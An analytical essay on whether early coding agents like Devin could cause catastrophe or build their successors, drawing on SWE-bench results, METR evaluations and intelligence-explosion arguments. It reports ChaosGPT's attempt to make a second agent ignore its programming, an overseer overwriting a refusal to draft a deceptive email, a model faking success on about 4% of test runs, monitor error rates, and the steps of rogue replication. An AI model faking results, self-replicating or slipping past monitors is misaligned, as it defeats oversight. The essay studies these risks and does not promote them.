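# Could an early coding agent cause a catastrophe? Present-day agents and systems able to build their successors

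## Devin, coding agents and what it means to build a successor

Devin is a coding agent that the start-up Cognition announced on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including code) that works in a loop with a programmer's tools to plan, write, run and correct software with little human help. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) lists Devin's tools as a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox, which is a computing environment isolated from other systems. The announcement, by Cognition's co-founder and chief executive Scott Wu, was also an advertisement. It showed Devin building websites, fixing bugs in public code and setting up the training of another AI model.

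Six days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Devin*, asked what could go wrong with such a program, for its users and for everyone else. He was uneasy about where such agents would lead, but not about Devin as it stood that month. He did not expect it to "build Devin 2 on its own", though he presumed it would help. He also did not expect it to cause an extinction event, "unless they really do not like shipping early products", a joke about companies that hold a system back until it is already very capable. Judging these predictions requires knowing what Devin could do in March 2024 and what would count as a Devin 2.

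### One bug, step by step

Three days after the announcement, Cognition published its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), which traces Devin's work on a small repair to scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that holds the prompts, tools and memory and the rules for calling the model again. The scaffold gives the model an issue, which is a user's written report of a fault, and a request to change the code. The model answers with an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the output to the model's input text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops or the time runs out. This is the general pattern, and Devin may differ in its details, which Cognition did not publish in 2024.

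In the scikit-learn case, the issue concerned a routine that should, before finishing, save the highest "lower bound" it has found. The issue gave a line of code and the place to put it, and Devin planned to follow this suggestion and inserted the line there. The line was wrong because it referred to a variable that did not yet exist at that point in the program. Devin then copied the test code from the issue into the library's test file and ran the tests, which ended in errors. With the error messages added to its text, the model revised the code, ran the test again, got a pass and stopped.

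A model limited to a single attempt would have submitted the broken edit. Cognition found that 72% of the successful runs took more than ten minutes, and took this as a sign that repeated attempts help. Long runs can also have other causes, such as slow tests, but the worked example is enough to show the benefit of repeated attempts without the timing data.

The repair did not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model itself. An agent can keep notes, and a scaffold can feed them into later sessions, but repairing bugs, however many, does not change the model unless somebody uses the records of those repairs to train it further.

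### What the 13.86% measured

The scikit-learn bug came from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 issues from popular open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the change that resolved it and at least one test that fails before the change and passes after it. Cognition drew a random quarter of the collection, 570 issues, and gave Devin only the issue text and a copy of the code, with 45 minutes for each. Devin resolved 79 of them, or 13.86%. The best earlier results, both from Anthropic's model Claude 2, were 1.96% without assistance and 4.80% when the tester told the model which files to edit.

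Devin's score was a large jump for its time. The sampling error is under three percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap between Devin's score and Claude 2's. But the comparison is loose, because Claude 2 had to write its change without running anything, while Devin could test its work and try again. Cognition also ran the test itself. It published Devin's edits for others to check but did not name the models inside Devin, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from better weights.

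Devin's failures give a fair idea of its ability. One issue required changing how a computer-algebra system compares rounded numbers. Devin edited the wrong part of the code and changed one comparison operator when four needed changing. In another, it had to make the same change in several files and missed two. Some issues were nearly impossible for anyone because the hidden test required the exact wording of an error message that wasn't mentioned in the issue. When Cognition let Devin see the final tests for a sample of 100 issues, its success rate rose to 23%.

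Mowshowitz's post wrongly gives 13.8% as the share of real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, that Devin could do from a bare prompt, although one of the posts he quotes correctly gives it as a SWE-bench score. Wu's announcement has a line about Upwork and a single demonstration, in which Devin runs a computer-vision model and compiles a report, but it gives no success rate for Upwork jobs. Whether Devin completed even that one job is disputed. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a team at the research lab Answer.AI that had later tried Devin recalled the early demonstrations as compelling. But according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, the software developer Carl Brown did the job himself in 36 minutes and argued that Devin had spent six hours failing at it.

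The slip matters a little because a SWE-bench issue comes with existing code and a test that determines whether the answer is right, while a freelance client may be vague about what he wants. Devin's real score was therefore evidence of a narrower skill than Mowshowitz thought, which if anything makes his low estimate of Devin more likely to be right.

### Three meanings of "successor"

Devin is a product made of a scaffold around a model, so rewriting the scaffold can produce a new version without changing the model's weights. If that counts as building a successor, Devin has helped build its successors from the start. *How Cognition Uses Devin to Build Devin* (Cognition, 2026) dates the practice to "the beginning", and AI Engineer, a conference organiser, recorded it in an account of a talk that Wu gave in 2024. In one week of February 2026, the company merged 659 of Devin's pull requests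 (proposed code changes) into its own code base, compared with 154 in its best week of 2025. By May, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), Devin accounted for 89% of the code committed by the company's engineers, and other agents accounted for the rest. Devin's contribution had been small for a long time before that, and its share was still 13% in December 2025, according to figures that the head of Cognition's Japanese business gave to the trade site @IT in *AIコーディングで人月モデル崩壊*.

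These are the company's own numbers, and it sells the product. If they are accurate, agents write practically all of Cognition's code, including Devin's. But that code does not include the model that does Devin's hardest work. Cognition has depended on other companies for that, and Devin's large improvements have tended to come when those companies released new models.

In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that moving Devin to the new model raised planning performance by 18% and scores on whole tasks by 12%, and doubled its speed. Cognition's engineers had to rework the scaffold to get these gains. The new model tended to cut work short as its text approached the maximum length it could handle, even with plenty of room left. The engineers fixed this by switching on a version with a limit of a million tokens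 (fragments of text) and letting it use only 200,000. They also tried replacing their own memory system with the notes that the model wrote for itself, and performance fell. The scaffold therefore matters, and the 12% gain came from the new weights and the new scaffold together.

Silas Alberti, who heads research at Cognition, gives more of the credit to the models. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he traces the first real jump to Claude 3.6 Sonnet in late 2024, after which use of Devin inside the company tripled, and describes another with Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. He says earlier agents stayed on task for minutes, "maybe an hour", while the new one worked for eight hours as he slept. On the hardest part of a coding test that Cognition designed, the score rose from around 10% to about 30%. This account is marketing by the model's supplier, and the eight-hour run is an anecdote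 about one night rather than a measurement. Still, Alberti credits the models even though Cognition, whose business depends on its scaffold, has some reason to play down their contribution.

An agent can rewrite its scaffold many times, but each round uses the same weights. Devin's history suggests that the bigger improvements come from replacing the weights.

Training a model by following a recipe is a different achievement, because it changes the model's weights, but people supply the method and the means. Devin did a modest version of this at its launch, when it set up the fine-tuning of a language model (further training of an existing model on new material) given only a link to a research repository. Other people had worked out the method and written the code in the repository, and the language model already existed. Devin got the procedure running, which is useful and often tedious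 work.

Building a better frontier model (one at or near the best of its day) from start to finish would require much more. The agent would have to decide what sort of model to build, gather or generate the data, obtain the chips, run the training, notice when it goes wrong and establish that the result is better than earlier models. Cognition itself does not do all of this. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on 24 November, presents Cognition's newest model, which is built on Kimi K3, a model trained by another developer. Cognition added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In the company's own tables, SWE-2.1 scores 41.3 on a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0, against 24.1 for its predecessor and 47.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at the command line, it scores 50.0, against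 65.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.7 for a newer version of Kimi.

Cognition's agents write nearly all its code, but the company still starts from someone else's weights. This is weak evidence about what the agents can do, because training a frontier model from scratch is extremely expensive and Cognition may not want to do it when it can build on Kimi and pay to use Claude. The case does show that the share of code an agent writes, even if close to 100%, is a poor guide to whether it could produce a frontier model.

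Taken literally, Mowshowitz's "Devin 2" is only the next version of a product, but in the same post he names recursive self-improvement as the obvious way for things to go wrong for everyone. In that process, each AI system builds a better one, which is then better at building the next. This requires new and better models, without people having to supply the crucial parts each time. The word "successor" is best kept for that demanding case, in which a new frontier model replaces the one that helped to make it.

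### Helping, doing it alone, and the size of the harm

Mowshowitz conceded that Devin would presumably help build its successor, but it is easy to underestimate how far that is from building one alone. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the number of pull requests that Cognition merged grew by a factor of 18.2 while its research and development staff doubled, according to the company's figures in @IT. That is about nine times as many per engineer, but a pull request can be one line or a thousand, so output per engineer did not necessarily grow ninefold.

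One reason for caution, from the same interview, is Cognition's estimate that engineers spend only about 20% of the development process writing code. The rest includes working out what the customer wants and checking that the result is sound. If agents made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would still take 80% as long, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Cognition's agents also investigate bugs and review each other's changes, so the actual gain there is probably much larger. But an agent that does 95% of a job still hasn't done it alone, and any necessary step that waits for a person limits the pace.

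Devin's latest form keeps people in that position. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes a program that manages teams of Devin agents for days or weeks, divides the work among them, and contacts a person when it is stuck or needs a decision. Wu told Shao that it is "always up to the human where we're driving to". That is how Cognition designed and sells the product, but it takes experiments to find out what the same agents would manage if nobody answered their messages. Some AI developers have tried to define in advance how independently an AI system would have to carry out AI research to call for stronger safeguards.

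The other half of the verdict concerns harm, and Mowshowitz considered only extinction-level harm, which could leave no human survivors. Catastrophic harm means deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster, from which humanity recovers. An agent might be unable to cause extinction but still able to cause a catastrophe, for example by disabling systems that hospitals or power networks depend on. A careless program can also do lesser, ordinary damage to its owner. Mowshowitz said he was terrified of running Devin on his own computer, but he treated that as a separate worry. His sentence does not cover the wide range of harm between ordinary damage and extinction, so reading "no extinction" as "no catastrophe" adds a claim he did not make.

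Whether an agent could cause a catastrophe and whether it could build its successor are separate questions. An agent could break into a computer network without being able to improve on itself at all. Another might design better models for years under supervision without hurting anyone. The fear that links the two questions is that a system able to build its successor would start a process that people could no longer stop.

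We need to know how much of a frontier model the agents of late 2026 can build without help, and whether the help they already give makes AI research speed itself up or only run somewhat faster. We also need to know what harm agents have done to real systems, what it would take to get from the worst of that harm to a catastrophe, or from a catastrophe to extinction, and whether it matters if the public sees the early versions.

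## Two views of the harm an early agent could do

Mowshowitz said only that Devin was not good enough to cause an extinction. A fuller argument would be roughly that, to kill a great many people, an agent would have to get a long series of steps right, many of them while people tried to stop it. Early agents make a mistake within the first few steps, and somebody notices. They also depend on a model that a company runs on its own computers, so the company can cut them off. If all of that is true, an early agent cannot do large-scale harm, whatever its user wants.

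Critics accept that the early agents were weak, but argue that an agent too weak to build its successor could still do serious harm. A person can help it with the steps it gets wrong, and it can do damage during an ordinary job. Critics also worry about agents that copy themselves, and about what the profits from harmless agents will pay for.

### How errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, that its mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is then 0.95 to the power n, which is about 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100. An agent can therefore look competent on short tasks and still fail at nearly all long ones.

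The assumption that a single mistake ruins the task is doubtful. Devin's first edit to fix the scikit-learn bug was wrong, but it corrected the edit after the tests returned errors. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the reliability of each step rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.05r, which makes a large difference over a long task.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
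|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 60% | 8% |
| Four-fifths | 82% | 37% |
| Nine-tenths | 90% | 61% |

An agent can also improve its odds by starting over after it fails. With a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 117 attempts. But this works only if failed attempts use few resources, nobody reacts to them, and they fail for different reasons. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and more attempts won't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all.

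The value of r depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. A software test reports a mistake within seconds and lets the agent try again, whereas a bank that suspects fraud may close the account. Agents would probably repair far fewer of their mistakes in a crime than in a programming task. Good results at programming therefore overstate the danger somewhat, though it is hard to tell by how much from programming tests alone.

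### What the first agents managed

The first agents that the public could run were very bad at repairing mistakes. On 30 March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that turned OpenAI's model GPT-4 into an agent. It gave the model a chain of prompts and a database that served as a kind of memory, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

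Somebody soon used Auto-GPT to set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Its other goals included world domination and immortality, according to The Decoder. The user ran it in "continuous" mode, which Vice said was supposed to keep it going until it reached its goal.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most powerful weapon ever built, and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It tried to pass some of the work to a second agent, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5. Futurism reports that the second agent said it stood for peace, and that ChaosGPT tried unsuccessfully to get it to ignore its programming. ChaosGPT then ran more searches, but produced only a Twitter account with some hostile posts. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, judged in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous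 weapons.

This was a stunt, with one agent and an absurdly large goal. Its failure is little evidence of what the same program could have done with a smaller goal, such as cheating one person out of his savings. It does show that in the spring of 2023 a malicious instruction and freedom to act were not enough to make an agent dangerous to humanity.

ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a more careful test later that year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined whether agents could keep themselves running and copy themselves without human help. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining a consenting student's login details with a deceptive email.

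The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than surviving and replicating in the real world, so an agent able to replicate should pass most of them. Failing them is therefore good evidence that an agent cannot replicate, though passing would have been much weaker evidence that it can, because replication would still have been harder.

The agents completed their task in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read articles on the BBC's website. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

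The agents often wrote a sensible plan and then failed at an obstacle that a person would have got past. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, who shared the target's name, then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of another website. Another agent had to make sure its scaffold would restart after a crash. It tested its work with a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if the researchers had not put a dummy in its place.

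Kinniment and colleagues saw agents recover from some mistakes, especially when the error message was clear. More often, the agents misread the cause, for instance by blaming a faulty password when the bug was in their own code, or repeated the same failing command. In the arithmetic above, r was therefore above zero but low.

The human overseers mostly left the agents alone, but when a model refused to help with the deceptive email, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, and the model usually carried on. This made the test easier for the agents, which strengthens the finding that they were far from able to replicate.

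But the researchers warned against relying on this finding for long. They had not fine-tuned the models, and they expected that fine-tuning even for an unrelated purpose could produce much more competent agents. They saw a hint of this in their own results, where the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an early version. They wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models unless somebody also tested those models during training. They took the next generation to mean roughly a hundredfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods).

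By the time Answer.AI tried Devin, agents had become occasionally useful. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results in 20 tasks. Devin copied data from one online service to another after reading the documentation for both, and built a small program to check historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn for a user who gave all his instructions by phone. It also spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment, which the hosting service did not allow, and invented features that the service did not have. One team member worked with Devin for hours on a check for conflicting data, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

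This was a small trial in which the users chose the tasks and judged the results, and several of the failures involved a programming tool that few people outside Answer.AI use. But a second trial had a similar outcome. An engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a cost of $212, and *Testing Devin* (2024) records one full and one partial success.

The Answer.AI trial supports the premise that early agents fail at long tasks, but it casts some doubt on the premise that people notice the failure. When the team asked for a simple visual theme, Devin delivered a page that looked right. The theme had no effect and the colours came from the default settings, but a team member discovered this only when he tried to change the theme. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the same problem in later agents, whose code often passed all the automatic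 tests but very rarely passed human review. Bad code that looks right is mostly a nuisance to its owner, but it would be a greater worry in a system that hospitals or power companies rely on.

### METR's inability argument

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm. METR made the fullest such argument when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. It restated the conclusion and explained its reasoning at length that November, in its evaluation of a slightly stronger model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

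METR looked for abilities that would probably have to appear before an AI system could take power from people, instead of trying to list every way it might do so. It settled on two. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise setting off a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and evades attempts to shut it down. METR reasoned that if a model is far from having either ability, the risk of a takeover is probably low.

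METR used time horizons to estimate how far away GPT-5 was. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times human contractors on a set of software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes.

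These two figures can also be used to check roughly how errors compound. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of human work, an 80% chance of success at 26 minutes would fall to 50% at about 81 minutes. GPT-5's success rate didn't fall to 50% until 137 minutes, a slower decline than simple compounding would produce, perhaps because it repaired some of its mistakes or because some long tasks are easy. The margins of error are wide, but the 95%-per-step example probably makes agents look worse at long tasks than they are.

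METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose either danger, and so was a model that improved on it by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, OpenAI's previous model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected that this would rise within six months to 13 hours 25 minutes, by April 2026, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might already have had equally capable models in private for some time. METR allowed for up to 20 hours and judged that even this would not be enough to pose either danger.

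That last judgement relied on experience, because the length of the programming tasks an agent can complete does not clearly show whether it could survive a fraud investigation. METR pointed out that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An agent that had to support itself financially while hiding from the police would need to be much more reliable. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours each, and it failed all five attempts at both, as GPT-5 had.

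METR's argument is much better than pointing at ChaosGPT, because METR measured abilities, extended the trend and left a margin, but it still has large gaps. METR relied on OpenAI's unverified statements about the model's training and its access inside the company. OpenAI also had to approve the text, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. A breakthrough or an unusually large training run could have broken the trend. The six months METR considered ended in May 2026, so its evaluation doesn't cover the agents of late 2026, which have much longer time horizons.

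METR did not assess misuse, which is the biggest gap in its argument when the question is whether an early agent could cause a catastrophe. The argument covers what an AI system might do independently of people, not what a person who wants to do harm might do with an agent's help.

### When a person gives the order

Such people exist. Someone set up ChaosGPT, though perhaps as a joke. The Center for AI Safety connected the episode with the "unilateralist's curse", a term for situations in which any member of a group can act alone, so the least cautious member decides what happens. If one user in a million would order an agent to do something terrible, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a million users gives the order, and with ten million users it is almost certain. The good intentions of most users therefore offer no protection once an agent can do severe harm and is open to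 everyone.

A person can also make up for an agent's weaknesses. The engineer at Liquid AI kept his subscription after his disappointing test. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he explains that he had learned to break large problems into smaller ones and to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work. A criminal could learn to do the same. The 0.6% chance of finishing 100 steps applies to an agent working alone, and it hardly matters if somebody checks the work every few steps.

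Defenders of the inability argument can reasonably reply that a person who can correct an agent's mistakes must understand the job, and may be able to do most of the harm without the agent. The agent's danger therefore depends on its uplift, meaning how much more harm the person can do with it than without it. For the agents of 2023 and 2024, that uplift was probably small for anything on the scale of a catastrophe.

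The harm could be larger for crimes that need little skill and a lot of labour. Kinniment and colleagues mention blackmail and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) as methods that could do great damage if many copies of an AI system used them at once. A criminal who can attack ten organisations at a time might be able to attack thousands, including hospitals. This could become a catastrophe even if the attacks were simple. But no amount of crime of this kind will kill everyone. To cause extinction, a person would need the agent's help with something like a biological weapon, and that would take far more than good code.

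### When an ordinary task goes too far

An agent can cause harm without anyone intending it. An agent that keeps looking for ways around the obstacles in a hard task may find one that its user would have forbidden, had they thought of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems with whatever means they can find.

Small cases are common in tests. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its longer tasks, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Human reviewers confirmed that the model had made a failed task look successful in 14 of them, about 4% of all runs. METR had noted in an earlier progress report that models cheat this way even though they can recognise that the user would not want it.

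All this cheating took place in tests and hurt nobody, and faking a result is very different from damaging a power network. Defenders of the inability argument can add that an agent that goes too far by accident has no plan to cause a catastrophe, so it would have to cause one by chance. That argument is reasonable for extinction but less reassuring for catastrophes, because a single wrong command can destroy a great deal if the agent has access to something important. The agent that nearly shut down its own scaffold was one of the weak ones of 2023, and it was guessing when it did so. The damage from such an error depends mainly on the agent's permissions, and people tend to give more permissions to agents that work well.

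### When an agent copies itself

Rogue replication would require several difficult steps. First, a copy of the model's weights would have to be outside the developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues do not assume that the agent steals them itself, since a person might steal or leak them. The agent would then have to earn money through freelance work or crime, spend it on computing power, install itself there, and change its approach when something failed. In METR's version, the agent must do all this while people are trying to find it and shut it down.

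Whether such a population grows depends on how many new copies each copy pays for, on average, before somebody stops it. If the average is 0.9, ten copies lead to about 100 in total before dying out, while at 1.1 they become more than a thousand after 50 rounds of copying. A small improvement in earning money or avoiding detection could therefore turn a population that would die out by itself into one that keeps growing. Defenders need to catch only enough copies to keep the average below one.

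Replication is not a catastrophe in itself, but Kinniment and colleagues worry about what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. The copies might run crimes on a huge scale, become better at designing weapons, or improve their own scaffolds and perhaps train more advanced successors. Harm from training successors does depend on the ability to build them, but the agent could gain that ability after it escapes.

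The inability argument is strongest for rogue replication. Every step has to work, the agent has no human partner to correct it, and mistakes involving banks or the police are much harder to recover from than a failed software test. The agents of 2023 could not even set up a Bitcoin wallet. METR still thought rogue replication very unlikely for the OpenAI models it expected by spring 2026. Tests run since that assessment have to show whether that has changed.

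### What the profits pay for

A harmless agent could also contribute to a catastrophe if its popularity persuades investors to fund larger training runs. Training a frontier model is so expensive that investors will pay for it only if they expect the model to earn the money back, and coding agents give them a reason to expect that. On this argument, the main danger of Devin in 2024 was that it helped make much larger training runs look profitable, and one of those runs might produce a dangerous model.

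Agents bring in revenue for the companies whose models they use. Auto-GPT was free, but Kahn notes that OpenAI charged the user for every call to its model, and an agent makes many calls. Cognition likewise pays Anthropic to use Claude. Investors were already funding AI assistants too. Kahn reports that by April 2023 the start-ups Adept AI and Inflection AI had raised $415 million and $225 million, respectively.

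The timing of those investments also weakens the argument. Adept and Inflection had raised their money before Auto-GPT appeared and almost a year before Devin, so investors were already interested before either agent came out. If Cognition had never existed, some other company would have sold a coding agent. Devin probably contributed very little to the size of later training runs, though the contribution of coding agents as a whole may be considerable. Mowshowitz's verdict holds either way, because it was about what Devin itself could do.

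### The off switch

In 2023, the provider's power to cut off the model was a good answer to most of these worries. Auto-GPT needed a paid call to OpenAI to generate each step, so OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT by closing one account. Cutting off the model is still a good answer when a single agent behaves strangely on a company's own servers.

Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer cannot switch off the agents that run on them. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in 2023 that people might one day base such agents on free models as capable as GPT-4 was then. Theft would also put the weights beyond the developer's control, which is why Kinniment and colleagues designed their test for a world in which the weights had already leaked.

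Stolen or freely available weights still need computers to run on, and a large model needs expensive ones. The companies that rent out these computers can close an account too, but they may not know what their customers are running. Several companies in different countries would also have to act, rather than just one.

Even with a hosted model, the provider has to notice that something is wrong. METR's monitor caught 95% of the known cases of cheating in a test set, but 13 of its 27 alarms about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false. Those false alarms came from about 3% of all runs. At that rate, a provider with a million runs a day would get about 34,000 false alarms daily, more than human reviewers could read. A careful criminal would also try to make his requests look like ordinary programming.

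An agent might also harm its own provider. METR points out that the two dangers it describes can arise before a model is public, and that agents could sabotage work at the companies that develop them. OpenAI assured METR that it did not depend on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work and that people had some oversight of any security-critical tasks the model performed. While that remains true, people can still shut the model down. But a company that let its agents run its security would be relying on them to report their own misbehaviour.

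### What would settle the disagreement

The obvious experiment for replication is to give an agent a realistic imitation of the whole task, since more programming scores will not settle the disagreement. People would play the fraud investigators and the companies that rent out computers, and the agent would get no help when stuck. Researchers could then estimate how many new copies each copy would pay for, and how often the agent recovers from a mistake that has alerted somebody. Consistent failure at the first identity check would strongly support the argument that agents are unable to replicate, at least until the next model is released.

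To assess the risk of misuse, researchers would need to compare people working with and without an agent on a harmless task that needs the same skills as a harmful one. Asking participants how much the agent helped would not be enough, because they can misjudge it. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. If novices with an agent could do what previously took a team of experts, the inability argument would fail for misuse, even if every agent still failed when working alone.

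The best evidence about accidents and the off switch is what agents have broken while doing ordinary work, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether the provider or the victim noticed first. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide some of this evidence.

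## Two views of AI systems that improve AI systems

In his post on Devin, Mowshowitz also wrote that the appropriate term for what happens after people fully automate software engineering is "singularity", meaning a point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. He thought there would then be few limits to what someone could ask a computer to do, and that the chance of no humans surviving the result was "rather high". He agreed with an estimate that full automation was at least three to five years away.

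Some people expect coding agents to turn into systems that build better AI systems, and expect progress to become very fast once they do. Others expect the process to stay slow or stall. The two sides disagree more about what AI research requires besides writing code than about how well agents write it.

### From Good's machine to the automated programmer

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described the first view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than people can. The better machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was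 docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was hopeful, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument has a gap, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better at designing, the next manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The gains level off at about 21% above the starting point. If every machine instead manages 10%, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times better than the original. We cannot tell from Good's premises which of these to expect. He also started from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, which skips the stage that coding agents have reached.

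In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to describe the earlier stages. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and modify itself. A seed AI would be weak at first, and would work on small parts of itself using clear measures of success that its programmers supplied. But any part it improved would then be partly its own work. If it later became more intelligent for some other reason, it could return to that part and improve it again.

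Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, in which knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but people's brains stay much the same. In a seed AI, the learner would improve along with the knowledge. He granted that an AI that had reworked only a few small components would add little to its programmers' work.

Yudkowsky was imagining a program with parts that an AI could inspect and rewrite. Nobody knows how to make today's language models much more capable by editing their weights directly, so a better model usually comes from more training. An agent can improve the code and data for a training run, but then it has to wait for the run to finish. Each round is therefore slower than he pictured, though improvements from one round can still help with the next.

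The length of a round matters a great deal. Yudkowsky (2013) later illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 further neutrons, so the reaction sustained itself, but it took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from atoms that broke down after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

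Yudkowsky's uranium example separates two questions that people often confuse: how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to, and how long they take. In his terms, AI progress could "fizzle" if that number is below one, burn steadily if it is slightly above one, or explode if it is well above one and the delays are short. He did not offer the example as evidence about AI, and the behavior of uranium does not prove anything about research.

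Mowshowitz replaced Good's all-surpassing machine with an automated software engineer, which sounds much more modest. Software engineering is not AI research, so he needed a reason to think that a system able to do the first could also do the second. He gave one in passing when he wrote that getting from Devin's simple jobs to large, maintainable projects seemed "AGI complete", meaning that only an AI with human-level general ability could do it. Such a system could presumably do AI research too. This makes his conclusion more plausible, but it also sets a very demanding standard for "fully automated". Cognition's figure of 89% of committed code does not come close to showing that an agent has met that standard.

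### Copies, speed and lost time

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but after that a company needs only more computers to run another copy. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought, thinks the top researchers behind the biggest advances in AI may number only in the double digits. He reasons that if an AI system could do what one of them does, its developer could run thousands or millions of copies around the clock.

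Speed is a separate advantage. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of sequential steps in the same time. Extra copies of a system help with many unrelated bugs, but they do little for a long chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. A faster system helps with both. Skills also spread more easily between machines than between people, since a developer can install a newly trained model everywhere at once, whereas a professor has to teach each student separately.

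AI agents already do some of the work of improving AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The figure measures effort rather than results, so a day an agent wastes on a hopeless idea counts as much as a day it finds a serious fault.

Faster progress would make other dangers worse, because many of the ways people respond to danger would not speed up with it. Suppose a safety test takes three months. If AI capabilities improved ten times as fast as before, they would advance during the test by as much as they used to in two and a half years. Laws take longer than safety tests, so they would fall further behind.

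*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that faster progress would mean bigger jumps between one model and the next, so society might never get to learn from the damage done by moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months over a rival would become a large gap in ability, which could let the leader take everything. A single AI system with bad aims might tamper with every later one. A few years of much faster progress would be enough to create these risks, even without an intelligence explosion.

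OpenAI says AI could speed up safety work as well, but concedes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Its caution seems right. Agents may find software faults very quickly, but hospitals still have to install the repairs, and parliaments still have to vote on legislation.

### A sharp line or a gradual handover

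Some people who expect rapid progress think the decisive moment comes when people no longer take part in AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this moment when he writes that each version of Claude could be built by the one before "without human involvement", as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports.

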